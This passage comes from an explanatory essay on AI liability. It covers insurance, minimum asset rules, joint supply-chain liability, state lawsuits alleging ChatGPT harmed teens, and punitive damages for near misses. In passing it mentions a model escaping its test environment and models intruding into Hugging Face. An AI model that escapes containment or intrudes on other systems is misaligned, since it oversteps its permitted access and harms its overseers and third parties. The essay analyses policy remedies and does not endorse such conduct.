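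An insurance exclusion removes someone who could have paid the victim. Its effect on safety may depend on how large the harm is compared with the company's assets. A hospital software company with $10 million in assets and no insurance would have to pay for a $5 million mistake itself, so it may be more careful to avoid one than it was when insured. But it can lose only its $10 million in a $1 billion mistake, so it has almost as little reason to prevent one as before, and no insurer now checks its work.

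Open-weight release could move risk to people who cannot pay. Developers commonly publish open-weight models under licences that disclaim liability. If a user with no savings causes $100 million in damage, the victim can recover something only if a court also holds the developer or a hosting company responsible. There is no good evidence that developers have published weights to escape damages, and most have obvious commercial reasons to publish them. A victim can also be unable to collect from a rich foreign developer, because a court may be unable to seize assets in another country.

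### Whom claimants sue

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

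The states filed separately but share the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the states' complaints and also describes five private complaints, one of them a proposed class action. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. The states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

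That settlement gives other claimants a reason to pursue large technology companies. Lawsuits are expensive, and private lawyers often receive a share of what they win, so they look for defendants with money. The risk of such suits is a strong incentive for OpenAI, which has a great deal to lose. But the suits provide little evidence about displacement, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, with no smaller company between it and the users who say it harmed them.

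Counting lawsuits would also be a poor way to detect displacement. If a dangerous service moved from a rich company to one with no assets, lawyers would have less reason to sue, and the number of cases could fall while the harm stayed the same. Researchers would do better to track incidents, record which company supplied the product, and check whether that company could have paid damages.

### Compulsory insurance

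If a company must insure itself against the full harm it could cause, its premium depends on that harm rather than on its assets. In the opening example, the premium would be about $10 million a year. A company that could not earn enough to pay the premium would have to make its product safer or stop selling it.

This has worked in the Texan oil industry. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made drillers buy private cover for environmental damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set the price according to each driller's finances and safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water protection rules less often, while large drillers' records hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost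 production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so this displacement made the rule work better.

Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to judge how careful a company is. Shavell shows that when they cannot, it can make companies less careful. An electricity company worth $200 million would lose everything in a nuclear accident, which gives it some reason to train its staff well. If it has a $1 billion policy and its insurer cannot see how well it trains them, it no longer has that reason.

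AI insurers have less evidence for judging risk than oil insurers in Texas, who can consult years of spills and violations. Companies that sell AI agents have short records and change their products often. Insurers could ask for safety test results, but any flaws in the tests would then affect their judgments of risk. The amount of cover also matters. Well owners usually have to provide a financial guarantee, but the Ford School at the University of Michigan reports that the required sums are often too low to persuade companies to seal their wells.

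A single fault in a popular model could also harm thousands of insured companies on the same day. An insurer can cover car accidents because few drivers crash at the same time. If all its AI customers use the same model, it may have to pay all their claims at once and could run out of money.

### Minimum assets

A government can instead require every company to own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out companies that ought to be in the market. The 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but is so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only $100,000. A careful owner who would pay $100,000 for the right to operate might still not have $2 million.

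For AI, a requirement of $1 billion would exclude most start-ups, including those whose products are harmless, and protect the largest developers from competition. A requirement low enough for start-ups to meet would do little about the largest risks. Companies might also satisfy the requirement on paper with assets that would lose their value in an accident. Much of an AI developer's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could wipe those out before any court awarded damages.

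### Joint liability along the supply chain

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any company that shares responsibility. If a small application company cannot pay, the victim can collect from the model developer or perhaps the cloud provider. An indemnity from a customer with no money would then protect the developer much less, so the developer would have a reason to check how customers use its model. It could also have less incentive to leave safety work to application companies.

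Shavell thinks extended liability reduces risk if the additional defendants have money and can control what the smaller company does. The Bestfoods evidence supports this, since pollution rose once parent companies were less exposed to liability. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. A cloud company that rents out chips often cannot see what its customers are doing, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies of it. Making those companies liable might not reduce risk, even though they would have to pay for the harm.

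Liability could also drive careful companies away. The oil companies that planned to carry less oil to the United States in their own ships were probably among those best able to prevent and pay for a spill. If AI developers became liable for everything their customers did, some might refuse to serve start-ups in medicine or finance, and those start-ups would then turn to a supplier with less to lose.

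### Damages for near misses

A court cannot collect a trillion dollars from a company after a catastrophe, but it could charge the company for risking one when the same conduct causes a smaller accident. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages of this kind for AI. Suppose a developer's conduct has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, such as a model that escapes its test environment but does little damage. If the court awards $10 billion for the near miss, the developer's expected payment is 10% of that, which is also $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could pay the $10 billion but not the $1 trillion.

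The calculation needs two probabilities that nobody knows. An award based on a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is ten times too high if the true chance is 0.01%, and ten times too low if it is 1%. Judges and juries would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by at least that much. A small developer could again go bankrupt rather than pay. A penalty of this size would also give every company a strong reason to hide its near misses, which are the incidents regulators most need to know about. OpenAI could hardly have hidden its models' intrusion into Hugging Face from the victim, but nobody outside a laboratory sees an accident that stays inside it. Courts would probably have to limit the award for companies that reported an incident promptly.

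### Harm larger than any company

Insurance, minimum asset requirements and joint liability all increase how much can be paid in damages, but only up to a limit. Suppose a developer, its insurers and its cloud provider could together pay $1 trillion, and a model could cause $5 trillion in harm. Liability would give them no more financial reason to prevent that harm than to prevent $1 trillion in harm. If the harm included millions of deaths, the payment would also come too late for the people who died.

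Near-miss damages avoid this limit only if the danger gives some warning. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, there would be nothing to penalise beforehand. Shavell mentions criminal penalties as another option, since a manager may fear prison even if the company has no money. But these also depend on someone being able to prosecute afterwards, and on managers taking a small chance of punishment seriously.

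Shavell's remaining remedy is to regulate safety directly, by requiring precautions before the activity begins. A developer with $10 million in assets then has to take the same precautions as one with $100 billion. But a company that obeys every rule pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still do too much of the dangerous activity. Liability can correct some of that for harms the company can pay for, such as those from bad medical advice or a failed trading agent, but precautions against a catastrophe have to be required in advance.
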